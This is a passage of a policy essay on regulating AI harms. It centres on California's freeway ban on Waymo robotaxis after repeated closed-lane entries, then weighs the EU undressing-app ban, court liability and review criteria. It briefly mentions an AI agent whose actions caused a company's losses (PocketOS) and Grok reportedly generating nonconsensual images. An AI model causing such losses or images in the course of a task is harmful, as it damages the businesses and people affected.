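Milder measures had already failed. After similar incidents on 18 May, the department imposed restrictions and Waymo made corrections. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the company also paused freeway rides and issued a recall. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, and the fault came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that vehicles entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo says none of these incidents caused a collision or injury.

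The state could have tried to keep the cars away from planned closures only. That would have required accurate lists from road agencies and would not have prevented the incident with the highway patrol, because police often hold back traffic without notice. The order could have been stricter, since it let Waymo continue on city streets.

The cost is harder to judge. Riders lose some fast trips, and they may be less safe if they travel with human drivers instead.

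### Whether a good average answers the complaint

Waymo's cars seem to be much safer than human drivers, according to the company's own figures. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes in total. An independent IIHS study of about 50 million earlier miles found 81% fewer injury crashes.

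However, Waymo's 82% figure has very little bearing on this complaint. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate one. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone does not affect it. Even on surface streets, the results vary widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, says that safety assessment "must be context-specific" and account for differences between regions, types of road and times of day.

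A good average safety record on freeways would be a more serious objection to the ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars would drive 50 million freeway miles a year, and that over that distance human drivers would have five serious crashes and Waymo's cars would have 2.5, not counting crashes in closed lanes. At the autumn's pace of 11 times in 40 days, Waymo's cars would also enter closed lanes about 100 times a year.

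| Chance that an entry seriously hurts someone | Serious crashes with Waymo | With human drivers instead | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 3 | 5 | 2 more a year |
| 1 in 40 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 1 in 20 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 fewer a year |

The 11 harmless entries do not show which row is right. Even if one entry in 20 seriously hurt someone, there would be a 57% chance of seeing 11 in a row that hurt nobody.

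Average safety is a good reason to let Waymo's cars drive and a strong objection to banning them from city streets. But it doesn't excuse a specific fault that the company can fix without losing the rest of the benefit. The road workers also have a complaint, because they bear the risk without having chosen to ride in the cars. A temporary ban limited to freeways seems proportionate, particularly because it gives Waymo a reason to collect the missing evidence.

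After the order, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It also issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for a fault that kept cars from staying stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and it still had no final remedy at the end of November. Rides on city streets continue. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and Potter reports that the agency has given no timeline for a decision.

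### Banning a whole use

California acted against one company because of what its cars had done. The EU's ban on undressing apps, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to every provider, whether or not anyone has complained.

According to Teichmann, the AI Act bans systems whose risks no reasonable safeguard could make acceptable. Credit scoring falls into the next group down, where the benefits outweigh the risks if the provider controls those risks properly. An app made to undress people without their consent belongs in the banned group because the harm is its purpose, and no safeguard could prevent that harm without removing the app's function.

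Case-by-case enforcement would also be too slow. An officer who settled ten complaints a day would need more than two years to deal with the pictures that Grok reportedly produced in its busiest hour. By then, people would have copied the pictures many times. A ban lets the regulator act against the supplier without first proving how much each victim suffered.

The ban's drawbacks are small by comparison. Some adults may lose a tool they would have used only on pictures of themselves. General image editors can stay on the market if their providers take reasonable measures to prevent this use, and regulators will have to judge those measures case by case. The police will still need to deal with people who make such pictures with software on their own computers.

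A total ban is a poor choice when the same use does both serious harm and a lot of good. As a compromise, the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for narrow purposes, such as finding missing people, and then only when the use is necessary and proportionate. The police must therefore justify each use, which seems right when the people they scan have done nothing to prompt it.

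### Leaving harms to the courts

Some people would leave most harms from AI systems to the courts. The best argument for this is that a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. For example, it will buy a $2 million filter that removes a 10% chance of a $50 million loss without a regulator's order, because the filter prevents an expected loss of $5 million.

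A company knows its own AI system better than an official does. A court judges past events with evidence from both sides, while a regulator that acts early has to guess. Only companies that cause harm pay damages, which go to the victims instead of the state. Lawsuits can also bring out information. The allegation that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police came from a lawsuit.

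This argument is convincing for losses like PocketOS's. The company knew what it had lost, records showed what the agent had done, and the businesses involved had contracts with each other. But it is much weaker for several other kinds of harm.

It is often hard to prove what caused a harm. If a chatbot caused ten of the 30 psychosis cases in the earlier example, each patient has a one in three chance of being one of them. A civil court normally asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused the illness, so all 30 patients could lose and the developer would pay nothing. The court could instead award each patient a third of their loss. The developer would then pay the right total, but two-thirds of the money would go to patients the chatbot had not made ill.

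A company also cannot pay more than it has. Take a company worth $2 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $2 million of it. A $10 million precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society and $1 million to the company, so the company would not buy it. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but only if insurers would cover such a large loss.

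Other harms are spread across so many people that each victim loses too little to sue. If a faulty pricing agent overcharges a million customers by $20 each, they lose $20 million in total, but hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $20. Group lawsuits help where the law allows them, provided that the victims know what happened, but someone whose credit record includes another person's late payments might never find out.

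People usually can't sue for damages over a near miss. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times without hitting anyone, so no road worker had an injury to sue over. If California had relied on such lawsuits, it would have had to wait until a car hit someone.

Courts work best when a known victim can trace a loss to a company that can pay for it. Regulators should concentrate on harms that don't fit this description. They can also make lawsuits easier, for example by requiring companies to keep logs and show them to people who were harmed.

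### Signs of too much intervention and too little

Nobody can observe directly whether a regulator is intervening too much or too little, but some signs are measurable:

| What to look at | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| Faults after a response | Restrictions remain long after tests show that the fault has gone | The same fault returns after a repair |
| Who discovers incidents | Developers test less or keep fewer records, so that they have nothing to report | Victims, police and journalists usually find out before the regulator |
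| What reports lead to | Nearly all of them concern trivial errors | Hardly any arrive, although millions of people use the system |
| What users do | Many move to services with weaker safeguards | Many complain about the same thing and nothing changes |

One case can show signs of both too little and too much intervention. Waymo's repeated entries into closed lanes suggest that California intervened too little between May and November. If the company fixed the fault in January but the ban lasted until the following winter, the state would have gone from intervening too little to intervening too much in a year.

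A fall in reported incidents could mean that systems have improved or that developers have stopped looking for problems. An auditor can tell which by checking whether the number of tests also fell.

### Reviewing and ending a response

Ziosi and her co-authors warn in their Carnegie report that responding to AI too early can entrench ineffective policies, while responding too late can leave society vulnerable to serious risks. When regulators impose a measure, they can reduce the risk of entrenchment by deciding what evidence would lead them to end the measure and when they will next review it.

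California's order meets only part of this standard. It lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but public accounts of the order don't specify how reliable the cars must be. The department could set a required level of reliability. If the cars used to enter one in every 500 closed lanes they came across, then by the 3/*n* rule of thumb used earlier for AI agents, 1,500 closures in a row without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the new software was better, and 15,000 would show that it was ten times better.

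Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Suppose the test cars came across 100 closures a night, and each time a specialist had to take over counted as an entry. The shorter trial would then take 15 nights and the longer one 150. The department could reopen the freeways in one area after the shorter trial and in the rest of the state after the longer one, and close them again if the fault returned.

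An automatic expiry date suits a measure based on thin or secret evidence, like the withdrawal of Fable 5, but not this ban. Waymo's fault was public, one attempt to repair it had already failed, and the company holds most of the data, so it is fair to expect Waymo to prove that the fault is fixed. But the regulator should then have a deadline for responding. If the DMV had to answer each of Waymo's submissions within 30 days and give its reasons, a ban meant to last until the repair could not continue merely because nobody had read the evidence.
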